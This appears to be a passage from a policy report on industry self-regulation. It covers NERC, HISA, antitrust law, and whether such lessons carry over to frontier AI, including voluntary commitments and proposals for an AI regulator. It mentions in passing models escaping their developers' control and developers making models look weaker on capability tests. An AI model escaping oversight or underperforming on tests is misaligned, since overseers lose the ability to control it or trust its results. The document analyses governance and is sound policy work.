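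A good match could also be luck. Suppose none of the six conditions mattered, and each matched a case's outcome only by the toss of a coin. A given condition would match at least seven of the eight cases with a probability of 9/256, or about 3.5 per cent. The chance that at least one of the six would do so is

1 − (1 − 9/256)⁶ ≈ 19%.

In practice the risk of a false pattern is higher, because anyone filling in the table already knows how each case ended and can mark a condition as "partly" met to fit the outcome. A better but still imperfect comparison is between the same industry before and after its rules changed, when most of its firms stayed the same.

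### Electricity after the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in Ohio spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, cutting off about 50 million people. The electricity industry had a self-regulatory body, the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), which it had founded in 1968 after an earlier blackout. But NERC's rules were voluntary, and it could not fine companies that broke them.

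A US-Canadian task force found that FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, had violated several of those rules. Three of its high-voltage lines had failed after touching trees that the company should have cut back. The task force recommended mandatory standards with penalties, and Congress passed a law providing for them in 2005.

NERC, now a corporation rather than a council, still drafts the standards. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve them and can order NERC to write one on a particular problem. The first standards became binding in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. NERC therefore gained both compulsory rules and a government backstop.

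North America hasn't had a blackout on the scale of 2003 since, but that is weak evidence that mandatory rules work better. In the 38 years before 2003, only the 1965 blackout cut off as many as 30 million people, so a couple of decades without one that large could easily happen under voluntary rules.

The industry's experience with cold weather is more informative, because we can compare advice with binding rules under the same body. In February 2011 freezing weather knocked out power plants in Texas, and FERC and NERC recommended but did not require that owners prepare their plants for winter. Ten years later plants froze again in a much worse storm, more than 4.5 million Texas homes and businesses lost power, and more than 200 people died. A binding standard for winter preparations took effect in April 2023.

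NERC membership was compulsory, but that didn't protect Texans in 2021, when NERC had addressed the danger of severe cold only with advice. FERC and NERC reported that power plants coped better with severe cold in January 2024. The new standard may be part of the reason, but storms differ, and owners had their own reasons to prepare after 2021. Failures in the natural gas supply also contributed to the Texas disaster, and NERC's standards don't cover gas wells or pipelines.

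### Horse racing under a national authority

State commissions had long regulated American horse racing, but their rules differed, and the industry's national safety accreditation programme was voluntary. In 2020 Congress created the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority (HISA), a private body whose rules need the Federal Trade Commission's approval. Its track safety rules took effect in July 2022 and its drug-testing programme in May 2023.

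The law applies mainly to races on which people in other states can bet. That gives HISA leverage, because a track that wants those bets has to follow its rules. The Texas racing commission kept its tracks outside HISA's control by stopping them from sending their broadcasts to out-of-state bettors, which meant giving up those bets.

The Jockey Club, which registers American thoroughbreds, keeps a database of horses that die within three days of a racing injury. The rate fell by 30 per cent before HISA began work, from 2.00 deaths per thousand starts in 2009 to 1.39 in 2021.

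Tracks outside its control provide a comparison. At tracks under HISA's rules the rate fell from 1.23 in 2023 to 0.90 in 2024, while at other American tracks it rose from 1.63 to 1.76. The difference-in-differences estimate is

(0.90 − 1.23) − (1.76 − 1.63) = −0.46,

or almost one death fewer for every two thousand starts. Part of this comparison comes close to an accident of history, because a court order kept tracks in Louisiana and West Virginia out, whatever their owners wanted.

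The estimate is still fragile. Both years come after HISA started, and the outside tracks hold far fewer races, so a few deaths can noticeably change their rate. Their surfaces, horses and veterinary care may also differ from those at HISA tracks. The figures favour the compulsory scheme, but they can't separate the effect of compulsion from that of better rules.

HISA has also faced the constitutional objection that brokers raise against FINRA. In November 2022 a federal appeals court in New Orleans held that Congress had given a private body too much power, because the FTC couldn't change that body's rules. Congress gave the FTC that power the following month, and another appeals court upheld the amended law in 2023. In July 2024 the New Orleans court accepted the amended rulemaking arrangement but ruled that HISA's enforcement powers were unconstitutional. The Supreme Court set that ruling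 aside in June 2025 and told the New Orleans court to reconsider.

### When antitrust law forbids a useful rule

NERC and HISA can punish firms because Congress authorised them to. Without such a law, competitors who agree to punish one another may break antitrust law. Lenox describes lobster-fishing communities in New England where people cut the buoys off the traps of those who overfish. Companies can't lawfully destroy a rival's property, organise a boycott against it or agree to raise the prices they charge it, and even fines can worry antitrust officials.

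The National Association of Broadcasters had a voluntary television code that capped the minutes of advertising in an hour, a limit many viewers would have liked. The code also barred advertisers from promoting two or more unrelated products in one short commercial. In 1979 the Justice Department filed an antitrust suit, arguing that these rules restricted the supply of advertising time and so raised its price.

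In March 1982 a federal judge ruled without a full trial against the limit on products. The association gave up its advertising limits in a settlement later that year and abandoned the whole code in early 1983.

Congress later restored part of the protection by limiting advertising in children's programmes. From the early 1990s, stations could show at most 10.5 minutes of it an hour at weekends and 12 minutes on weekdays. A government limit avoids the antitrust problem because it doesn't require competitors to agree.

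Joint rules can still be legal after the broadcasters' case. According to the FTC, antitrust officials became more receptive to self-regulation as they understood its benefits better, though plain price-fixing remained a crime. An industry can also publish information about a firm's conduct and let customers decide how to respond, which carries less risk than organising a boycott.

Government supervision can protect even a bad rule from antitrust law. The New York Stock Exchange long required its members to charge customers fixed commissions. In June 1975 the Supreme Court rejected an antitrust challenge to the practice because Congress had given the SEC authority over commissions. The SEC had abolished the fixed rates eight weeks earlier, after letting them stand for four decades.

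## Can evidence from low-stakes sectors guide the governance of AI?

Most of the bodies described so far deal with harms that society can absorb. If a shop sells a violent game to a 14-year-old, a parent can return it. A broker who cheats customers does more damage, but a court can order repayment. The AI failures that worry people are larger. An abstract by the law professor Kevin Frazier, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), lists cyberattacks, biological weapons, mass surveillance and models that escape their test environments. It isn't obvious that we can learn anything about those from a scheme for checking teenagers' ages.

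### Why the lessons might carry over

The reasons firms cheat don't depend much on what they sell. In the ten-firm example, a firm that cut back on safety kept the whole saving and bore only a small part of the risk. An AI developer that skips a month of testing also gets the whole benefit of releasing early, while others share the risk. It can free-ride on more careful rivals, and if it helps choose the people who write the rules, it can press for lenient rules.

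Aviation shows that danger alone doesn't remove these incentives. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American aviation regulator had let Boeing certify 96 per cent of the parts of its 737 MAX. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the regulator's interests, but in internal surveys 39 per cent perceived undue pressure from management and 29 per cent feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Forest auditors who may lose a client by being strict face much the same problem, though far less is at stake.

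Low-stakes sectors also offer more cases with measurable results. The FTC could send hundreds of children into shops and count how many bought a game. Nobody can run that kind of test on a reactor meltdown. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Some of those works acknowledge that they reason from a single history, with no way to observe how it would have gone otherwise.

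### A body that nobody has tested

One argument against applying this evidence to AI is that failures in low-stakes sectors are easier to detect. Sales of games to children are frequent and visible, so a self-regulatory scheme that isn't working soon looks bad. A catastrophic AI failure might be irreversible, might happen only once, and might give outsiders no warning.

A body that guards against rare events can therefore look successful for years because nothing has tested it. Suppose a serious test has a 5 per cent chance of arriving in any year. The chance that a new body gets through its first ten years without one is

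0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%.

A self-regulatory body can spend years publishing standards, holding meetings and truthfully announcing that no member has had a disaster before a severe event tests those standards. Texas power plants received advice on winter preparations in 2011, but the most severe test of that advice came in 2021.

Smaller failures may provide some of the missing evidence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that accidents are unavoidable with any new technology and that learning from them quickly might prevent bigger ones, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Engineers in dangerous industries similarly treat near-misses as early warnings of the failures that eventually cause serious harm, as Brundage and colleagues explain.

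Lessons from small failures help prevent large ones only if both have the same causes. A developer that stops its chatbot from giving wrong medical advice may learn little about how to keep a model from attacking a power grid. The nuclear industry ran into this problem at the Davis-Besse plant, where acid ate into a reactor's lid during years when the industry had few emergency shutdowns.

### If it fails for cookies, must it fail for AI?

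Companies' failure to honour the Do Not Track browser setting doesn't by itself show that they can't be trusted with a technology that could kill people, because higher stakes change how everyone else behaves as well as how tempted companies are to cheat. Congress showed little urgency about Do Not Track, and most users never noticed a harm they could blame on a particular advertiser. A danger that frightens people may attract inspectors, insurers and legislators who would never have concerned themselves with cookies.

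High stakes can also give firms a motive to regulate themselves, as nuclear operators said they had. Public support for nuclear energy fell from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. The article argues that the largest AI companies are now hostages of one another, as nuclear operators were. David Victor argues more broadly in the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026) that firms in finance, biotechnology and aviation also regulate themselves because they fear disaster and stricter government rules.

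The ten-firm example helps show when fear of an accident is enough to stop firms from cutting safety spending. Each firm that cut it saved $8 million and raised the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points. When an accident cost each firm $50 million, cutting was worthwhile. If an accident cost each firm $5 billion, a firm that cut would add $100 million to its own expected losses, so none would cut, even without a self-regulatory body.

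But a firm cannot lose more than it is worth, the problem that compulsory insurance is meant to solve. If each firm is worth $300 million, cutting adds at most

0.02 × $300 million = $6 million

to its expected losses, which is less than it saves, so it will still cut. A firm worth $5 billion will also cut if its managers believe that doing so raises the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, because they then expect to lose $5 million.

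The leading AI developers are worth far more than $300 million, so they have a lot to lose from a moderately bad accident. But they have less reason to distinguish between an accident that would bankrupt them and one a hundred times worse. People in the industry also disagree about the danger. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has called recent warnings about AI irresponsible, CNA reports. Nuclear operators founded INPO just after one of their reactors partly melted, when the danger was harder to dismiss.

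AI developers also face more competitive pressure than nuclear operators did in 1979. Live Science notes that if one AI company pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel compelled to follow. A developer therefore has to weigh the risk of an accident against the risk of falling behind. In 1979, state regulators generally set power companies' prices, and an operator that paused to fix a reactor had little reason to fear that a faster rival would take its customers.

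### How much should one success count?

Suppose we think there is an even chance that a certain design for a self-regulatory body is sound, meaning that it would do its job under pressure. An industry with little at stake then adopts the design, and it succeeds. A sound design would succeed there with a probability of 0.8, but a poor one would succeed with a probability of 0.6, because members give up little by complying. The chance that the design is sound rises only to

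0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 57%.

In a hazardous sector, a sound design might succeed with a probability of 0.6 and a poor one with a probability of only 0.2. A success there raises the chance to

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%.

These numbers are invented, and different ones would give different answers. But in general, a success is informative only to the extent that a poor design would have failed.

With the same numbers, four independent successes in low-stakes sectors would raise the chance to 76 per cent, about as much as one success in a hazardous sector. This supports studying sectors with many cases. But successes are often not independent, since several schemes may have done well simply because their rules were cheap to follow.

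Failures can be more informative than successes. With these numbers, a single failure in either sector would lower the chance that the design is sound from 50 to 33 per cent, a drop of 17 points, whereas a success in the low-stakes sector would raise it by only 7 points.

A hazardous sector provides strong evidence only if something has tested its self-regulatory body. In the earlier example, American reactors had a 64 per cent chance of a clean record if peer inspection halved the risk, and a 41 per cent chance if it did nothing. If we start from even odds that inspection halved the risk, their clean record raises that probability to only 61 per cent, hardly more than the 57 per cent from one success with video games.

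The hazardous sector may also have little in common with AI. If there is only an even chance that a design's soundness in a hazardous sector is evidence of its soundness in AI, the 75 per cent falls to about 63, halfway back to our starting estimate.

### How AI compares with the other sectors

The table compares frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, with four of the sectors described earlier. The entries are rough judgements.

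| | Game ratings | Stockbroking | Chemicals | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone reverse the harm? | Usually | Often, with compensation | Not deaths or lasting pollution | Not after a major release of radiation | Often for small errors, perhaps not for an escaped model |
| How often do failures happen? | Daily | Daily | 81 reportable accidents in 2023 | Small faults often, meltdowns very rarely | Small failures often, no catastrophe so far |
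| Can outsiders trace a failure to a firm? | Yes | Usually, sometimes years later | Usually | Yes | Sometimes |
| How fast does the product change? | New games constantly, but similar content | Slowly | Slowly | Over decades | Within months |
| How many firms are there? | Many publishers, few console makers | About 3,200 | About 1,500 in the 1990s | Few | A handful |
| Can foreign rivals avoid the rules? | Rarely | Rarely | Some can | Rarely | Yes |
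| Can the government judge the work itself? | Yes | Yes | Largely | Yes | Only partly |

The small number of AI firms makes self-regulation easier, because each developer can watch the others and has more to lose from an accident that discredits them all. Most of the other differences between AI and low-stakes sectors make self-regulation harder.

A government can close a reactor, as the NRC closed Peach Bottom, but it can't easily recall a model that thousands of people have copied. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out that nuclear fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, while AI models spread easily once someone releases their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Foreign developers can use such a model without belonging to any American body, whereas a foreign game publisher has to get its game onto an American console.

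Responsibility for an AI failure may also be hard to assign, and penalties deter a firm only if it expects to be held responsible. One company may train a model, another may build a product on it, and a criminal may misuse the product. *New rules?* (Smakman and Davies, 2024), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, lists assigning responsibility among the main difficulties in regulating AI. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that no single human actor is fully responsible for some of AI's effects.

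The methods that worked best in other industries work less well for AI because models change so quickly. The highway institute could grade a car and then wait several years to see whether fewer of its drivers died, but an AI developer may have replaced its model several times by then. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, or in how people use it, can make an accurate audit misleading within days or weeks.

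Publishing grades may also be harder for AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out that no FINRA examination has ever produced a national security secret, but tests of the most capable models soon will. A public report that a model is unusually good at designing weapons could help buyers avoid a careless developer, but criminals could also use it to choose which model to steal.

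The gap in government expertise matters most because studies of past schemes gave more support to a credible government backstop than to any other condition. Hatz notes that nuclear technology began under state control, while private companies dominate AI. Frazier argues in the paper's abstract that existing government systems can neither detect the risks of the most capable models nor judge whether developers' safeguards are adequate. Brundage and colleagues add that public agencies struggle to match private salaries, and that overseers who don't understand a product can end up approving whatever the company has decided. A government could reduce the problem by paying more, since it is partly about money.

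### When the developers don't know either

In most of the earlier cases, firms knew things that regulators did not. The broker in DeMarzo and colleagues' model sees how an investment turned out, and Rockstar knew what was on its disc. Inspections and penalties can get firms to reveal or act on what they know.

An AI developer may not know about the dangers it is expected to disclose. A model learns much of its behaviour from data, and its developers can't always explain or predict what it will do. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* describes the resulting risks as unknown unknowns. A developer could follow every rule, report its tests honestly and still release a dangerous model. A fine for hiding test results would not help if the tests had missed the danger.

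Other industries have managed without fully understanding their products. Regulators approve some medicines before anyone knows exactly how they work, because trials can measure what happens to the patients. Measuring results is harder for AI because, as *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out, people disagree more about what a test of AI should measure than about what counts as success in a drug trial. Brundage and colleagues say food inspectors can also draw on a century of science that AI auditors don't have.

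The low-stakes cases mostly concern how to make firms do what everyone already knows is right. Shops selling games, for example, already knew how to check a teenager's age. AI developers also have to find out which precautions work, and INPO's system for sharing reports of equipment faults is a closer precedent for that than anything in the games industry.

### How researchers choose their precedents

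Anyone who wants self-regulation to look good or bad can pick the cases to suit, so it matters how researchers select them.

Loke, in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, written during a fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, collected 20 possible precedents and spent an hour or two on each. Loke scored them 1, 3 or 5 on whether private actors led the effort, whether it addressed harm to third parties, and whether it concerned a technology, as opposed to something like forests or food. The total score was a weighted average:

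score = (2 × private + 2 × technology + harm to third parties) / 5

Harm to third parties is the criterion closest to what is at stake, but it counts half as much as either of the other two. A private technology scheme with the minimum score for harm gets (10 + 10 + 1) / 5 = 4.2. An effort led only partly by private actors to contain a serious danger gets the same score, (6 + 10 + 5) / 5 = 4.2.

Loke judged seven of the cases somewhat similar to AI and dropped one for lack of information. The two most successful of the remaining six were an attempt by physicists in 1939–40 to keep nuclear research from Germany, and a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California where biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering. Scientists led both efforts, not companies competing for customers. Loke also wanted to score how far the participants' interests conflicted, but lacked enough information.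 That is a serious gap for anyone planning an AI self-regulator, because conflicts of interest explain many of the failures described earlier. Loke's findings still partly agree with those cases, in that self-governance was more likely when the danger was obvious, the field was small and the government looked ready to step in.

Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, took a more systematic approach for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They noted that earlier researchers had mostly chosen their cases by intuition. They studied American federal agencies, not self-regulatory bodies, and scored them on five measures:

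- the number of restrictions in their rules, based on words such as "shall" and "must"
- the share of their staff with doctorates
- their fines against large companies
- how often their rules mention risk assessment
- how often their rules mention uncertainty

They then picked the regulators in about the top 5 per cent overall, a cut-off they call arbitrary. The Environmental Protection Agency ranked first, and the SEC and the NRC were also on the list.

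These measures are crude. An agency can write "must" many times and never enforce its rules, and a count of doctorates misses outside advisers. More importantly, the researchers tried to measure how much each agency dealt with unlikely but catastrophic risks, but discarded the results as invalid. They therefore could not rank agencies on the feature that most clearly separates AI from video games. They present their list as cases worth studying and say that a high score is not an endorsement.

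Other researchers choose sectors that resemble AI in particular ways. Smakman and Davies picked British rules on medicines, finance and carbon emissions, partly because those sectors also involve a few powerful companies and a lot of uncertainty. They concluded that voluntary schemes can't substitute for public regulators that have real enforcement powers. Steele reached a similar view from finance alone in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026). So did NTIA, the American government's telecommunications agency, which considered accounting, medicine and cybersecurity in *Learning From Other Models* (2024). Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they drew mainly on sectors that already had public regulators.

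Analogies can also mislead people who use them without thinking. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* counts 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, a weapon and electricity. It doesn't oppose using them, but warns that settling on one hides the others and the policies they would suggest. It cites an experiment in which people who read crime described as a "beast" were more likely to favour tougher policing than those who read it described as a "virus". *The Digital Gorilla* calls this problem the analogy trap.

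Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful because the two differ, in reply to critics who say they are too different for the comparison to help. Many writers have asked whether the international agency that inspects nuclear material could be a model for AI, and concluded that software is too hard to monitor in the same way, which is a lesson even though the precedent did not fit. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, matches precedents to different kinds of AI instead of relying on a single analogy. Nuclear governance may suit dangerous systems that need scarce resources and physical equipment, and the internet's looser rules may suit systems that pose little risk.

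### Which inferences survive?

Of the evidence from low-stakes sectors, warnings about incentives apply best to AI. If a company can replace a strict auditor with a lenient one, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, whether it is checking a forest or an AI model. A fine smaller than the profit from cheating won't deter an AI developer any more than it would a chemical company. High stakes could counteract these incentives, but anyone who expects this should be able to say who will lose money or power if the developer cheats.

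Positive lessons apply to the parts of AI governance that resemble age checks. Outsiders can check whether a developer published the test results it promised or reported an incident on time, because such duties come up often enough and compliance is visible enough. The games industry's experience with undercover shoppers is good evidence that regular checks like these can improve compliance.

The size of an effect in a low-stakes sector doesn't carry over to AI. Sales of M-rated games to children fell by 72 percentage points, but we can't use that figure to estimate how much a similar body would reduce the risk from AI. A good record on age checks also doesn't show that a body would stop a profitable release when its staff suspect a danger they can't yet prove. The Peach Bottom nuclear plant is a better guide to that situation, and INPO's private warnings didn't close it.

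## What have AI companies agreed to, and how do plans for an AI self-regulator compare with the record?

AI companies have been making joint safety promises since 2023, long enough to see how well they kept some of them. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the US government. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* announced the commitments and a plan to pursue legislation, which Congress has still not passed. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

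The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect their models' weights from theft and report what the models can and can't do. Breaking a promise carried no penalty, and the White House set up no system to check whether the companies kept their promises.

Also in July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit association for the safe development of the most capable models. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum shares information and drafts advice on good practice, but it cannot punish members.

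### How 16 companies scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company had a programme to detect insiders who might steal its model weights. Two researchers scored each of the 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

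Total scores ranged from 13 per cent for Apple to 83 per cent for OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The average was 52 per cent in the full version of the study and 54 per cent in the shorter version that Wang and colleagues published at a conference. Companies did worst on securing their model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on that commitment, and none scored more than 67 per cent.

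A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, and a company has good reason not to reveal its defences to thieves. But at least one company had published enough to pass each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably have said more.

Some of the high scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92 per cent on labelling AI-generated sound and pictures, partly because those that made no models for generating them passed automatically. All 16 companies passed the indicator on reporting what their models can do, which also helps to promote the models. None passed the indicator on helping citizens to understand the technology.

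Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent and the other companies 39 per cent. (The scores that Wang and colleagues list for individual members imply a slightly higher average, about 77.) The Forum may not explain the gap, because its members are also among the largest developers and all of them signed the commitments in the first round. Membership itself helped companies pass an indicator on sharing information about risks, but that indicator counted for only about 3 points out of 100. The study has no scores from before 2023, so it can't show whether the commitments changed what any company did.

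### Promises that depend on rivals

Competition has since weakened some of the companies' promises. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out the safeguards it needs before releasing a dangerous model. OpenAI said in the new version that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would announce the change and stay more careful than the rival. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards. It argued that pausing while less careful developers carried on could make the world less safe.

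ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* describes a wider pattern over the past year of developers backsliding on their commitments and allegedly reinterpreting their own rules. ARI campaigns for standards set by government, so it has an interest in making this claim.

An exception for rivals' behaviour can apply more often than it seems. Suppose a developer has five rivals, and each has a 10 per cent chance of releasing a risky model without proper safeguards in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is

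1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

If all six developers have the same exception, one developer's careless release lets the other five relax their commitments too. The exception is still useful, because a firm that expects its rivals to respond in kind has less to gain by cutting corners first. A developer that keeps its promise whatever its rivals do may also lose customers to one that made no promise. A self-regulatory body could remove the need for such exceptions, but only if its rules also bound the careless rival.

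### One accord with two names

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*, which Trump posted online as the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* (Yeni Safak, *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*). The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists under SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

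The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the four "layers" of control that each company accepted. Each agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and report the results to an independent committee of its board. The accord also says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

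The September document had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| What each company should have in place | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Its own staff team watching over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | December 2026 |
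| A published timetable for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Minimum internal standards for those controls | January 2027 |
| A board committee meeting on compliance (an aim only) | January 2027 |

The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. The White House called the January standards "minimum internal standards" in a statement quoted in The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company will therefore write its own, and the six companies could meet the January deadline with different minimums.

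The auditor judges whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are meant to do. Auditors do much the same for the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Researchers found that those audits had no discernible effect. The accord's auditors might do better, because AI companies' controls are newer and probably have more obvious faults. But the company hires the auditor, as a forest owner does.

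Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, similarly objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

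### Has the Standards Authority launched?

The accord gives each company its own controls and auditor, but no shared regulator. In a separate project, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a self-regulatory body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. In late September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. It does not appear to have launched by early December.

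The idea of an AI self-regulator is older than the alarm about AI that spread in September. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, cites a report that the talks began after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published an essay in July proposing an American body similar to FINRA. Stan reports that the companies at first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order on it failed to win enough support inside the administration. The companies then went ahead without the government.

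These three companies asked for a government supervisor and didn't get one, which is unusual among the cases described so far. Game publishers and chemical companies regulated themselves partly to avoid government rules. The AI companies' request is weak evidence against the suspicion that they want a regulator only for appearances. But they would pay for the body and help design it, and they risked little by supporting it while the administration was unlikely to agree.

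According to reports that Stan cites, the authority would set rules for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Nobody has said how it would enforce these rules. It could complement the accord, which needs someone to certify its auditors. But the companies have to hire their first auditors by 31 December, and the authority may not exist by then.

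### Hassabis, the Treasury and a supervised SRO

Hassabis's own plan differs from the one his company is now pursuing. In an Economist interview, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *Demis Hassabis has a plan to harness AI safely*, he said it was important that the new organisation was "not just an industry body". But he thought an ordinary government agency would be too slow and short of resources, so he proposed a testing body that the industry would fund and the federal government would supervise. Joining would be voluntary at first, but he expects it to become mandatory.

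Hassabis would define a frontier model by its scores on chosen tests instead of the computing power used to train it. Because only capability would matter, nobody would need to decide in advance whether the rules cover academic or open models. But developers would have a reason to make their models look weaker on those tests. He would go ahead without international agreement, because he thinks other countries will follow American rules to keep access to American technology and customers. Sam Altman of OpenAI has instead called for an international effort that America would coordinate.

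Treasury secretary Scott Bessent helped develop another plan, for an independent regulator modelled on FINRA and reporting to the SEC. The SEC has more experience than any other agency in overseeing such bodies. But Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, points out that the agency lacks the technical expertise and the arrangements for secret work needed to judge tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

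Thomas, a Harvard law graduate who has worked at the White House budget office, proposed a supervised SRO for AI in April 2026 and has published the most detailed design. Any company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ calculations would have to join. Only a handful of companies meet that threshold today. The supervising agency would control the threshold, because existing members would be tempted to set it to suit themselves, and would later replace it with a test of capability. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but couldn't vote on them.

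Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board by two or three. A new independent member would need majority support from both groups, so that companies respect the people who judge them. Thomas doesn't discuss the risk that industry members could use this rule to block any candidate they thought too strict. On a board with nine industry members and eleven independents, five industry members would be enough to do so.

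Every rule would need the supervisor's approval. The supervisor could also order the SRO to write a rule on a particular danger by a deadline, and impose its own if the result was inadequate. Thomas includes this power because an SRO left alone would find it in its own interest to write one set of rules that satisfied the law and then stop. NERC's advice on preparing power plants for winter stayed voluntary until after the 2021 disaster in Texas, which shows why a deadline might matter.

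Thomas says good engineers cost about $1 million a year each. To pay for them, the SRO would collect a levy from companies that sell computing power, which would pass it on to their customers. No single developer could then threaten to withhold the SRO's income. But Google would be on both sides of this arrangement, since it sells computing power and develops models.

Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give a government agency the same advantages, including high salaries and an industry levy, but argues for an SRO on the grounds that Congress has repeatedly given these features to private bodies and never to a direct regulator. This argument is about American politics and would be weaker in a country whose government can pay its own experts well.

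### A public agency, or many private bodies?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for binding rules like those for cars, aeroplanes and drugs, with agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as the model. A government agency would avoid the conflict of interest that arises when companies vote on their own rules. But it would still have to rely on the companies for expertise, as the FAA did when it let Boeing certify most of the 737 MAX. Amodei has also suggested placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, which might help an agency check what it would otherwise have to take on trust.

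The Los Angeles Times column *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) is sceptical of all such calls and argues that AI companies support regulation as long as they have designed it. It contrasts Amodei with Altman, who wants lighter regulation and says the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. If the leaders of two founding members disagree this much, the authority may settle on rules that suit the less cautious one.

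The Cato Institute would rather have several small private bodies, each under a different agency. One for cyberattacks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. It argues, partly on constitutional grounds, that courts would demand close supervision of a single body that could block any model, which would bring back the delays self-regulation was supposed to avoid. Under Cato's plan, private experts would write and run the tests, but an agency would make or promptly review any decision to punish a company or stop a release.

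Cato acknowledges that companies might choose the most lenient body, and wants a federal minimum to prevent this. A harder problem is that no existing agency covers some dangers, such as models that escape their developers' control. Such a model might also attack computers. Cato would leave some of these questions to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal centre that tests AI models.

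Dean Ball, a policy analyst, went further in 2025 and proposed private regulators that compete for developers' business. The government would license them, and a developer that chose to join one would get protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Competition might produce better tests and stop any one regulator from becoming slow. But the developers would be the customers, and like forest owners choosing between two labels, they would have good reason to pick the cheaper one. The government could cancel a lax regulator's licence, but it would first have to recognise that the regulator was lax.

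Some critics think oversight of AI should not start with the industry. ARI accepts that developers' expertise should inform the rules, but says those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write them. Two Brookings pieces also call for more than self-regulation. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler wants to ensure that AI companies make decisions in the public interest. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) argue that only legislation can restore trust, and that the rules should include the views of civil society and the people AI affects. None of the three companies planning the authority has said whether these groups would have a vote on it.

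### How the plans do on the six conditions

The table compares the planned authority and Thomas's SRO on the six conditions that seemed to matter in other industries. The entries for the authority could change, because the companies have published little about it.

| Condition | Planned authority | Thomas's supervised SRO |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders or inspectors see the harm and trace it? | Partly | Better, but not fully |
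| Does a chokepoint compel firms to take part? | No | Yes, by law |
| Is the checker independent? | Unclear | Mostly |
| Is there a credible backstop? | Weak | Yes on paper |
| Does the rule spare the main source of revenue? | Often not | Often not |
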